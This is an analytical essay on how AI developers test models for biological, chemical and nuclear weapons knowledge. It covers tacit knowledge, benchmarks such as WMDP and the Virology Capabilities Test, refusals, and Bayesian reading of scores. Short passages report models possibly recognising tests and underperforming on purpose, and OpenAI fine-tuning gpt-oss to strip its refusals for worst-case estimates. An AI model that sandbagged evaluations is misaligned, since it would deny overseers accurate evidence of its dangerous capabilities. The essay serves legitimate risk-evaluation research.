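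Neither example isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Livermore designers were trying new designs and materials, not just following instructions that worked. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry, which no plan could have supplied. Pakistan is a closer test. According to news reports that Dennis treats with caution, China gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and this made little difference to how fast Pakistan developed its own. But Pakistan, Livermore and the Soviet Union all eventually succeeded, and Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows weapons development but doesn't stop it.

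For biology, the fullest case is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*. For her 2014 book of the same name, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that the skill to work with living organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining them, because they behave unpredictably and respond to small changes in handling. Skill with one organism doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and a process that works in a small sample may fail in larger quantities. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's collection of extracts from the book, includes her figures for past programmes.

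| Programme | Duration | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Bombs with several traditional agents, but only exploratory work on engineered ones |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, with no missiles to deliver the agents |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
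| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Only poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest of these to the small groups that safety frameworks address, and the spending figures suggest that a lack of money didn't stop it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failures to poor organization as well as missing skill. In the Soviet Union, Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo, leaders set unrealistic goals and chose scientists for their loyalty, staff faked results to avoid punishment, and secrecy kept people from sharing what they had learned. Someone working alone with a model would avoid many of these problems but would have no colleagues to help.

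The American programme largely failed to produce a weapon that met military requirements, but a weapon that falls short of them can still kill many people. The record is therefore better evidence about what a reliable military weapon requires than about the minimum a terrorist would need.

### Brent and McKelvey's reply

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) dispute the importance of tacit knowledge. They argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They say that people can describe the important parts of the work in words, and that language models can too.

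Brent and McKelvey begin with a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal expertise but made explosives in 2011 through complex chemical syntheses. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, and take these as evidence that text can convey such tasks. Finally, they talked with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that the models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

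The Norwegian case shows that at least one person without formal training managed difficult technical work, but not how many others tried and failed. It also concerns chemicals, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on the unpredictability of living things. The conversations show that the models could give correct instructions, but not whether a reader could carry them out, which is the point in dispute.

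Vogel had discussed the same virus twelve years earlier. Researchers in New York State made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. According to Vogel, they succeeded only after they had learned to recognise by sight and feel when one ingredient was ready. People without that know-how failed to repeat the work, even with free access to the materials and written protocols. Her account and Brent and McKelvey's can both be true, because with a model, unlike a printed protocol, users can ask questions, describe what they see and get suggestions for what to change. Only an uplift trial in a laboratory can show how much of the missing skill this help replaces.

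The cell-culture trial is evidence against the extreme version of either view, since many novices succeeded without AI and some failed with it. So is nuclear history, in which groups that lacked tacit knowledge generally acquired it, but only after time and failed attempts. If a model reduces the time and failures involved, it makes the most difference to people who can make only a few attempts. Suppose it raises the chance of passing a difficult stage from 20% to 40% per attempt. Someone who can try only twice, because she is short of money or afraid of discovery, goes from a 36% to a 64% chance of passing. Someone with ten attempts goes from 89% to more than 99%.

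Ho and Berg (2025) think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, they observe that expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. One of these is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange secretly. This obstacle is largely gone for the many people who already have such access.

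The skill a task requires also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine and train staff to use it. Manufacturers built much of the skill into the equipment without anyone having to put it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that machines rarely automate a whole task and that people need experience to notice when they go wrong. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* agrees with most of her argument but doubts that the barriers will hold up as well as she expects. An estimate of the skill needed at any stage should therefore include the date it was made.

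### Chemical weapons

The obstacles to making a chemical weapon may differ from those to making a biological one. Chemicals don't mutate or die, so a written procedure may be more reliable than it is with a living organism. Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons but made the nerve agent sarin, which it used in 1995 to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway.

OpenAI nevertheless prioritizes biological tests, because a biological attack could be more severe, and uses them as indicators for both biology and chemistry. That makes sense if the aim is to guard against the worst outcome. But a model could remove an obstacle in chemistry that has no counterpart in biology, and the biological tests would not detect it.

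*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports chemistry results separately, using the chemistry questions from the WMDP set. These questions cover several stages, from synthesis and procurement to purification and deployment, so a single accuracy figure would not show which stages the model knows most about. To someone who already knew the chemistry but couldn't obtain the materials, a ten-point gain on procurement would matter differently from a ten-point gain on general chemistry. The report acknowledges that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate the capability to make a chemical weapon.

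### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Obtaining fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, is a formidable early obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. OpenAI noted, in explaining why it made nuclear and radiological capabilities a research category, that basic information about weapon design is already public. People lack the fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise to make a working weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that a nuclear programme needs large facilities just to produce its material, whereas a biological programme can obtain its materials more easily but has trouble using them.

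Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough fissile material. Even if a model guaranteed success at every other stage, the group's overall chance of success could not exceed 1 in 10,000. A high score on questions about weapon design would be very weak evidence about the danger from such a group.

A government that already has the material may mainly lack expertise. Dennis describes reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers how to make specialised components. If so, Iran went to some trouble to get knowledge that it could presumably have worked out alone in time. A model with the same expertise might save a state years. But a developer could not find out whether a model would help in this way from a test based on public sources, because such a test covers the knowledge that a state can most easily get elsewhere. OpenAI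 plans to consult the US government on how to assess the risk. In the meantime, it trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests how well they refuse.

OpenAI's reasons apply less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Making one requires neither fissile material nor a working bomb design, the two largest obstacles to making a nuclear weapon. OpenAI calls the risks "related but distinct" and prioritizes nuclear research because it expects nuclear risks to be much more severe. The Preparedness Framework doesn't separately explain what would stop someone from making a radiological weapon, so an outside reader can't tell whether a model's knowledge would matter more for a radiological weapon than for a nuclear bomb.

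## Choosing a test of biological and chemical knowledge

Once evaluators know where a lack of knowledge would stop someone, they need questions that cover that knowledge. Common tests range from textbook facts to why a laboratory experiment failed. They also differ in format, which affects the scores. A model can get about 25% by guessing when each question has four options, but almost nothing when it must write its own answers. Evaluators therefore usually compare a model's score with human experts' scores on the same questions.

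### Facts about hazardous subjects

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the closest of these tests to a textbook exam. It has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, each with four options. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

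A public test of this kind could itself teach people something dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* therefore asks about "precursors, neighbors, and components" of hazardous information and leaves out the most sensitive information. A precursor is something people learn on the way to the hazardous knowledge. A neighbour comes from the same topic and is almost too sensitive to print, as some of the chemistry questions are. A component is one part of something dangerous. The paper gives the example of a cyberweapon, whose parts can be covered by separate questions. The benchmark also excludes anything subject to US export controls.

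These precautions make the test safer to publish but limit what it covers. Even some of the more specialised biology topics consist mainly of knowledge an unskilled person can easily find online. The team added nothing about releasing pandemic pathogens, so the test covers that stage mainly through the history of attacks. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because the team designed them to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, not to measure practical skill.

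### Mistakes in published protocols

The research organisation FutureHouse built the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, or LAB-Bench, to test whether models could be useful assistants to biologists. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading papers, interpreting figures, manipulating DNA sequences and understanding protocols (the written instructions for experiments). The benchmark doesn't focus on dangerous work.

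Safety evaluators have made particular use of one part, ProtocolQA. Each question adds a serious mistake to a published protocol, describes what happens when someone follows it, and asks how to fix the protocol. For the cell culture, the faulty protocol might leave the cells in the enzyme for far too long, killing them.

OpenAI turned 108 of these questions into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model can't recognise the right answer in a list. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the indicative threshold is 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Astra scored 41%. By contrast, Ho and Berg considered the multiple-choice LAB-Bench largely saturated in 2025, when models were much weaker. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could tell a user what to do should prefer the short-answer version.

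Ho and Berg doubt that the invented mistakes resemble those people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a newer test from the software company Benchling that addresses the first problem by using changes scientists made to published protocols. But such questions have no single clear answer, so grading them requires more judgement.

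### Troubleshooting in virology

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers problems that arise during laboratory work with viruses. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions, intending them to be practically relevant and impossible to answer by searching the internet. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, including none, and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely works.

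Experts averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-areas. The strict scoring may account for much of the low score. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she gets the whole question right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Someone who judges 90% of the statements correctly would score 53%. A model that scores twice as high as an expert may therefore be only moderately better at judging individual claims.

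OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of the 36 experts, and Astra scored 56%. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, higher than any human expert tested. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real danger than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it targets tacit knowledge in virology.

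Scores from different reports may not be comparable, because developers use different versions of the test. OpenAI used 350 questions in May 2026 and 322 in September. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a version with 279 questions and uses only the 107 that don't require images, on which experts scored 21.1%. A gap of a few points between scores in two reports could come from the choice of questions.

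VCT also excludes explicitly hazardous material. The Beam report pairs VCT with the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers similar laboratory problems for pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. A model with good knowledge of general virology but little knowledge of those pathogens could do well on VCT and poorly on the second test.

### Questions for people who have done the work

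The multiple-choice questions on biological threats in the gpt-oss model card come from a tacit-knowledge set that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. The set's 60 four-option questions cover all five stages of creating a threat. To answer some of them, an outsider would have to track down the scientists who wrote the relevant papers. The questions have never been published, so models can't have memorised them, whereas later models may have seen WMDP's public questions during training.

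For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down protocols they had personally used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then introduced realistic mistakes, such as poor mixing technique, and described the failed result. The benchmark has 156 short-answer questions, three for each of 52 protocols. Because the protocols aren't online, a model can't answer by comparing the faulty version with the original, as it might in ProtocolQA.

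The table gives OpenAI's September 2026 results for Astra.

| Test | Questions and format | Indicative threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322, select all true statements | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108, short answer | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
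| Tacit-knowledge set | 60, four options | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Some thresholds are harder to reach than others. On the tacit-knowledge set, OpenAI compares the model with the experts' consensus, which is usually more accurate than any one expert because individual mistakes cancel out. The gpt-oss model card gives the 80th percentile of individual experts on this set as 63%, a score Astra would have only just reached without any adjustment for refusals. The TroubleshootingBench threshold is the 80th percentile of twelve experts, so it depends on the two or three who can score above it.

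### When a model refuses to answer

Astra often refuses questions about dangerous biology, so a test that counts refusals as wrong answers may underestimate its knowledge. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct, as a conservative upper bound. Astra passes the threshold on the tacit-knowledge set only when refusals are counted as correct.

OpenAI later released GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved life-science organisations. It has the same parameters as Astra and no additional training, but refuses less, so comparing the two shows how much refusals affect scores. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions in the set written with Gryphon Scientific, compared with 29.2% for Astra. It answered 78.3% correctly, 15 points more than Astra, and new knowledge can't explain the gain.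 With refusals counted as correct, it scored 85%, five points below Astra. The difference is only three questions out of 60, but it fits the expectation that Astra would have got some of the refused questions wrong.

OpenAI avoids this guesswork in its tests of Critical biological capability, where it reports results from a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

Web access can distort comparisons too. World-Class Bio is a SecureBio test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. OpenAI corrected Astra's score on it from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had web search in the original test and the models it was compared with did not.

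### What a written question leaves out

In all these tests, an expert has done part of the work before the model gets the question. The expert who writes a troubleshooting question has noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and described them precisely. A novice with a failing cell culture may see only a cloudy dish and may not think to mention that she left a bottle open, so a model with the relevant knowledge might never get the information it needs to apply it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices who worked with models, though still at a computer.

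Tacit knowledge is also hard to test with questions, because a specialist has to put at least part of the skill into words and a grader needs a correct answer to compare with the model's. If nobody can state exactly how a healthy culture looks or how firmly to tap a dish to loosen the cells, no question can fully test that knowledge. A model could earn full marks for advising a firm but gentle tap, but a novice would still have to learn by trial and error how hard that is. Image questions test somewhat more of this knowledge because the model has to interpret what a scientist would see, but someone else has prepared the sample and taken the picture.

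Ho and Berg note that multiple-choice tests generally don't measure physical skill. High scores should therefore matter less to someone who thinks the main obstacle is manual skill. They should still concern someone who thinks the main obstacle is tacit knowledge in the broad sense, since not all tacit knowledge is physical.

Separate questions also can't show how a model would perform over a long project. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions and a user who follows the model's advice gets each one right 90% of the time. If any mistake ruins the work and mistakes are independent, the project succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the user and the model notice and correct half of the mistakes in time, success rises to 36% (0.95²⁰). Separate questions might measure the 90%, but not how often the user and the model recover from errors. Troubleshooting questions come closest because they ask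 for the cause of a failure, but the model still gives one answer and never has to try something else when its suggestion fails.

### Which tests developers used and what they disclosed

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight developers in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common public ones were VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP.

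In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public multiple-choice biology tests. By mid-2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most of them and were approaching full marks. Of the three most common sets, all but VCT were largely saturated.

Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less, and Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological evaluations. Developers rarely ran one another's private tests, so readers often couldn't compare two models of similar ability.

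Even Anthropic's descriptions left important gaps. In one trial, participants used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk and reported that participants with only the internet scored 25%. A fivefold improvement would be a score of 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain whether the scale went that high. Ho and Berg accept that developers must keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers, but they doubt that this explains why developers left out the range of possible scores or how hard they had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

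*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, which suggests that developers could disclose more without revealing kinds of information that other developers haven't already published.

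OpenAI's September 2026 report gives the number of questions and the threshold for each test in the table above, and the number of experts for all but the tacit-knowledge set. But some descriptions differ from those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published four months earlier. The system card describes the 54% for ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, while the September report describes it as the 80th percentile. These are different standards, so at least one description is probably wrong. The system card also describes the 22.1% for virology as a median, while the September report describes it as a mean. Neither discrepancy affects whether Astra passed, but both make it harder to know how the model compares with a typical expert.

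Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They also concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the tests couldn't rule out the possibility.

### Which questions still separate models

An average score hides that some questions are more informative than others. If every recent model answers a question correctly, it can't show which model knows more. In a study for RAND, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to find the questions that still reveal differences between models.

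Item response theory comes from the testing of people. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version,

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The remaining figure, a, is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance rises as ability passes the difficulty.

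Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 3. On an easy question (difficulty −2, discrimination 1), they have a 98% and a 99% chance of answering correctly, so the question barely separates them. On a hard question (difficulty 2.5, discrimination 2), the chances are 27% and 73%. If a test has 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, the models average about 91% and 97%. The better model answers almost three times as many of the hard questions correctly, but the overall scores make it look as though the test is nearly saturated and little has changed.

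Ellison and colleagues found this kind of pattern in biology. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of difficult ones still distinguished between models, and recent gains were concentrated in that group. Developers should therefore report results on the hardest questions separately, because an overall average could hide a large improvement on them. The researchers describe these tasks as theorised to be relevant to real-world risks. The method can show that a question is difficult and informative about ability, but people still have to judge whether the answer would help an attacker.

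A question may also be difficult because its official answer is wrong. Item response theory can help detect this. Better models would be no more likely to give the official answer, so the question's estimated discrimination would be close to zero or negative. Bad questions may be one reason a test stops being useful well before models reach 100%. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it, even though Astra scored only 48% with refusals counted as wrong and 63% with them counted as correct.

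The method can also reduce the number of questions a test needs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies it to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety tests, answered by 192 models, and reports that 1% to 3% of the questions can predict a model's performance. A test that short would suit frequent checks during training. But it might miss an unusual strength, such as detailed knowledge of one dangerous subject in an otherwise ordinary model.

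Developers are also adding other kinds of test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. The model can't have read the answers because the results are unpublished, but OpenAI collected only 21 of them, from seven academics, which allows only a rough comparison between models. In another test, the model carries out part of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. Unlike question sets, this test requires a sequence of decisions, but it still involves no physical work.

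### Specific danger or general ability

A test of hazardous knowledge ought to detect a particular danger, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that WMDP scores mostly follow a model's general capability. They scored each model's general capability on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and reading. They combined the results using principal component analysis, which finds the single combination that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. For models trained to follow instructions, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation.

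Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by general capability and by WMDP score, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation was −87.5% for biology and −81.1% for chemistry, where 100% means identical rankings and −100% means exactly opposite ones. The figures are negative because they scored WMDP for safety, so more correct answers gave a lower score. The more capable models therefore generally knew more hazardous biology and chemistry. The relationship is about as strong as the 81.5% correlation they cite between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams that test much the same thing.

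Ai2, an AI research institute, analysed individual questions and similarly found that WMDP results were more strongly associated with general reasoning than with the behaviour that other safety tests measure.

WMDP can still measure hazardous knowledge. More capable models probably know more about dangerous subjects because they have learned more about most subjects. But an evaluator who already knows that a new model is generally stronger learns little from a higher WMDP score. Comparing the score with what the model's general ability predicts would be more informative. For example, if models of similar ability usually score 75% and a new one scores 90%, its training may have included an unusually large amount of material on hazardous biology. A score of 50% could mean that the developer filtered out such material or removed the knowledge after training.

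These correlations may not hold among today's leading models. Ren and colleagues included both very small and much larger models, and a wide range of ability tends to produce a high correlation. Among a few leading models that all know the basic facts, differences in training data or refusals might matter more. The study also covered WMDP but not VCT or OpenAI's private sets, so evaluators need to measure the correlation separately for those tests. If scores on a test of obscure laboratory knowledge followed general ability just as closely, the test could still serve as an early warning, but cheaper general tests might provide much of the same warning.

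### Starting from the threat

Most of these tests start from a body of knowledge, such as virology or published protocols, on the assumption that it matters to an attacker. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework of Ackerman and colleagues instead derives its questions from the tasks involved in an attack. WMDP also started from possible attacks, but it had to leave out the most sensitive knowledge to be publishable.

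This structure lets evaluators trace each question to something an attacker has to do. If a model gives excellent answers about growing bacteria but poor ones about obtaining equipment, evaluators can compare this with where they think a particular attacker would get stuck. A single score for biology would hide the difference. The structure also shows which tasks have few or no questions, whereas a set of virology questions offers no comparable list of gaps.

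The approach depends on whether the analysts have described the threat correctly. If they overlook a way around a difficult task, the test won't cover it. Because the framework's first set of questions concerns bacteria, it may also not cover knowledge that matters mainly for viruses or chemicals. Unlike multiple-choice questions, its 1,010 open-ended prompts need specialists to judge the answers. A developer testing every new model this way would have to pay specialists each time or use an automated grader, which it would first have to check against the specialists' judgements.

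## Interpreting high and low scores on a knowledge test

Suppose evaluators think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it could give the kind of help a capability threshold describes. They then give it a knowledge test with a pass mark. How much the result should change their estimate depends on how often dangerous models pass and how often harmless ones do.

Dangerous models should nearly always pass a knowledge test, because they can't be dangerous without the knowledge. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that 98% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 98 of those pass and 2 fail. Of the 900 harmless models, 90 pass and 810 fail. Only 2 of the 812 models that fail are dangerous, so a fail cuts the chance of danger from 10% to 0.25%. Of the 188 that pass, 98 are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance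 to 52%, but a model that passes is still almost as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(dangerous | fail) = P(fail | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(fail).

Here that is 0.02 × 0.1 ÷ 0.812, or 0.25%.

A pass is much weaker evidence of danger when harmless models also know the material. Models learn biology from their training data whether or not they could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. If 70% of harmless models pass, 630 of them pass along with the 98 dangerous ones, and a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only to 13.5%. A fail would still lower that chance to below 1%, but few models fail a test this easy.

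Suppose that poor elicitation also cuts the dangerous models' pass rate to 70%. Both groups then pass equally often, so a model's chance of being dangerous stays at 10% whether it passes or fails. In practice, poor elicitation would probably lower the harmless models' scores too, so the test would keep some value.

| Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
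|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 0.25% | 52% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 98% | 70% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

If a small lapse in elicitation lowers the dangerous models' pass rate from 98% to 90%, the risk that remains after a fail rises almost fivefold, while the risk after a pass barely changes. The remaining risk also depends on the starting estimate. If the evaluators had started with a 50% estimate that the model was dangerous, a fail on the best of these tests would have lowered it to 2.2%, so a developer shouldn't reuse an estimate it made for an older and weaker model.

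### Why a dangerous model might fail

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each question, can by itself change a model's score. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of Code World Model (CWM), a coding model with open weights, using six options for the system prompt. On questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, CWM's accuracy ranged from 20.2% to 24.0%, so the choice of prompt could put it below or above the human experts' 22%. An elaborate prompt that asked CWM to act as a panel of three world-renowned experts led to lower accuracy than no system prompt. Meta used no system prompt for its main results on these questions.

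A model that refuses to answer can score as low as one that doesn't know the answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on long-form questions about biological threats. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused. After the team trained it to comply and trained it further in biology, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Some refusals are harder to spot. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes responded to a hacking challenge with general advice instead of trying to solve it, which may help explain why it solved none of the hardest challenges.

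A model may also lack knowledge that its user can look up, such as the correct version of a faulty protocol, so Astra's low score on ProtocolQA doesn't rule out much risk. Evaluators can partly allow for this by giving the model search tools. When Meta asked models about the findings of particular scientific papers, the models scored much higher once they could search a library containing those papers.

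A model might also recognise a test and deliberately answer badly, a problem that SecureBio considers unsolved.

Developers have a reason to want low scores when high ones can trigger expensive safeguards. SecureBio warns that a company could then suppress its model's performance on the test while the underlying ability keeps growing.

Running more tests helps only if they wouldn't all go wrong for the same reason. With the rates from the first example, if a model failed two independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous would fall from 10% to about 0.005%. If the same bad prompt caused both failures, the second adds no evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents a similar counter-argument to Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers, namely that some of the tests were less independent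 than their number suggested. The reviewers also drew on experience in safety-critical industries to argue that tests of behaviour alone can't provide the assurance that a high-stakes deployment needs.

### Why a harmless model might pass

Test questions sometimes leak into a model's training data, and the model may then repeat the answers without being able to apply the knowledge. SecureBio recommends keeping some questions private and using canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find test files in their training data. Developers may also train on test questions on purpose. Wallace and colleagues trained a model on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so those questions could no longer measure what that model knew. Leakage makes a high score less meaningful, but a low score is still informative because a model that has seen the answers and still gets them wrong probably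 lacks the knowledge.

Guessing inflates scores too. If a model knows a share k of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest blindly, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4.

A model that knows half the answers will therefore score about 62.5%. Real models often do better than blind guessing, because they can eliminate an unlikely option or pick up patterns in how people write test questions, so the formula tends to overstate what they know.

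### Estimating the worst case

A test shows what the evaluators got out of a model with the prompts, tools and time they had. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because someone might later get more out of the same model, without changing its parameters, by connecting it to a better search tool or writing software that helps it keep track of a long task. OpenAI watches for such advances and reassesses its tests as needed, but it can't withdraw a model once it has released the parameters.

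Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing. They also trained one version, with web browsing, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

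The biology training raised scores substantially, partly by removing refusals. The resulting model did well on written questions about biological threats but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge set and scored below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its High threshold, so the comparison suggested that even a maliciously trained gpt-oss was also below it. The version trained for hacking barely improved. The original model had not been refusing those challenges, and most of its failures came from poor time management and similar weaknesses in long tasks.

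An ordinary test run is much weaker evidence for ruling out dangerous capability, because it doesn't show how much an attacker's extra training would add. But the conclusion still depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3, and the trained model's scores are not an upper limit. The team had limited training data and used simple tools, and it acknowledged that a more thorough attacker might get further.

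### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio ranks theoretical arguments as the weakest evidence, followed by tests of a model on a computer, uplift studies in a real laboratory, and actual incidents, which rank highest. Tests on a computer vary widely in value, and a long task in a simulated research environment is better evidence than a multiple-choice exam in college virology. SecureBio doesn't rank demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation with a model. They can prove that a model did something once, but SecureBio thinks they should illustrate stronger evidence rather than replace it.

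Developers rely heavily on the second level because it is cheaper. SecureBio estimates that a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model. A laboratory study large enough to give a clear answer costs millions, and researchers might manage one a year. SecureBio hopes to connect question sets to laboratory results. If participants in a laboratory study failed because their model gave bad advice on a particular method, researchers could check whether newer models answer questions about that method correctly. Questions that reliably tracked success in the laboratory would give a cheap estimate of uplift.

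SecureBio currently considers the link between scores and potential harm poorly understood, and its work has shifted accordingly. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. The security nonprofit NTI (2026), which convenes a working group of evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, states that no current biological evaluation directly measures risk.

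SecureBio also stresses that a false rule-out is far worse than a false alarm. Suppose a missed danger is 100 times as bad as the burden of safeguards. Safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. A fail on the best test in the table leaves a 0.25% chance, which is below that threshold, but with slightly weaker elicitation it leaves 1.2%, which is above it. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and even a fail on the best test doesn't justify going without safeguards.

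### Reading the Code World Model and Beam reports

CWM scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, another open-weight model from Meta. The margin of error is about two points for each score, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. CWM refused none of the questions, so refusals didn't lower its score, and it seems to know less of this material.

CWM's scores don't rule out dangerous capability. It answered about 990 of the 1,273 questions on one test correctly, and correcting for guessing suggests that it knew around 70% of the answers. On two harder tests it roughly matched human experts, scoring 23.8% to their 22% in virology and 31.2% to their 31% on human pathogens. If the knowledge in these tests is a prerequisite for causing harm, CWM has a good deal of it.

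Meta instead compared CWM with similar open models. It found that CWM scored at or below their level and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk. The scores mostly support the finding, except on BioLP-Bench, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. CWM scored 17.7% on it, below gpt-oss-120b (25.0%) but above Llama 4 Maverick (15.9%) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder (12.5%).

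Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Meta did not train CWM further to test how dangerous an attacker could make it. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That may be right about most malicious users, but a single expert could post a modified version online for everyone else to use. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already modified many open models to remove their refusals and posted the results online.

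In November 2026 the American company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, it scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions, near the bottom of the range across the models tested (58.6% to 78.2%). As the report acknowledges, accuracy on these questions doesn't prove operational capability, but a model with a modest score may still have it.

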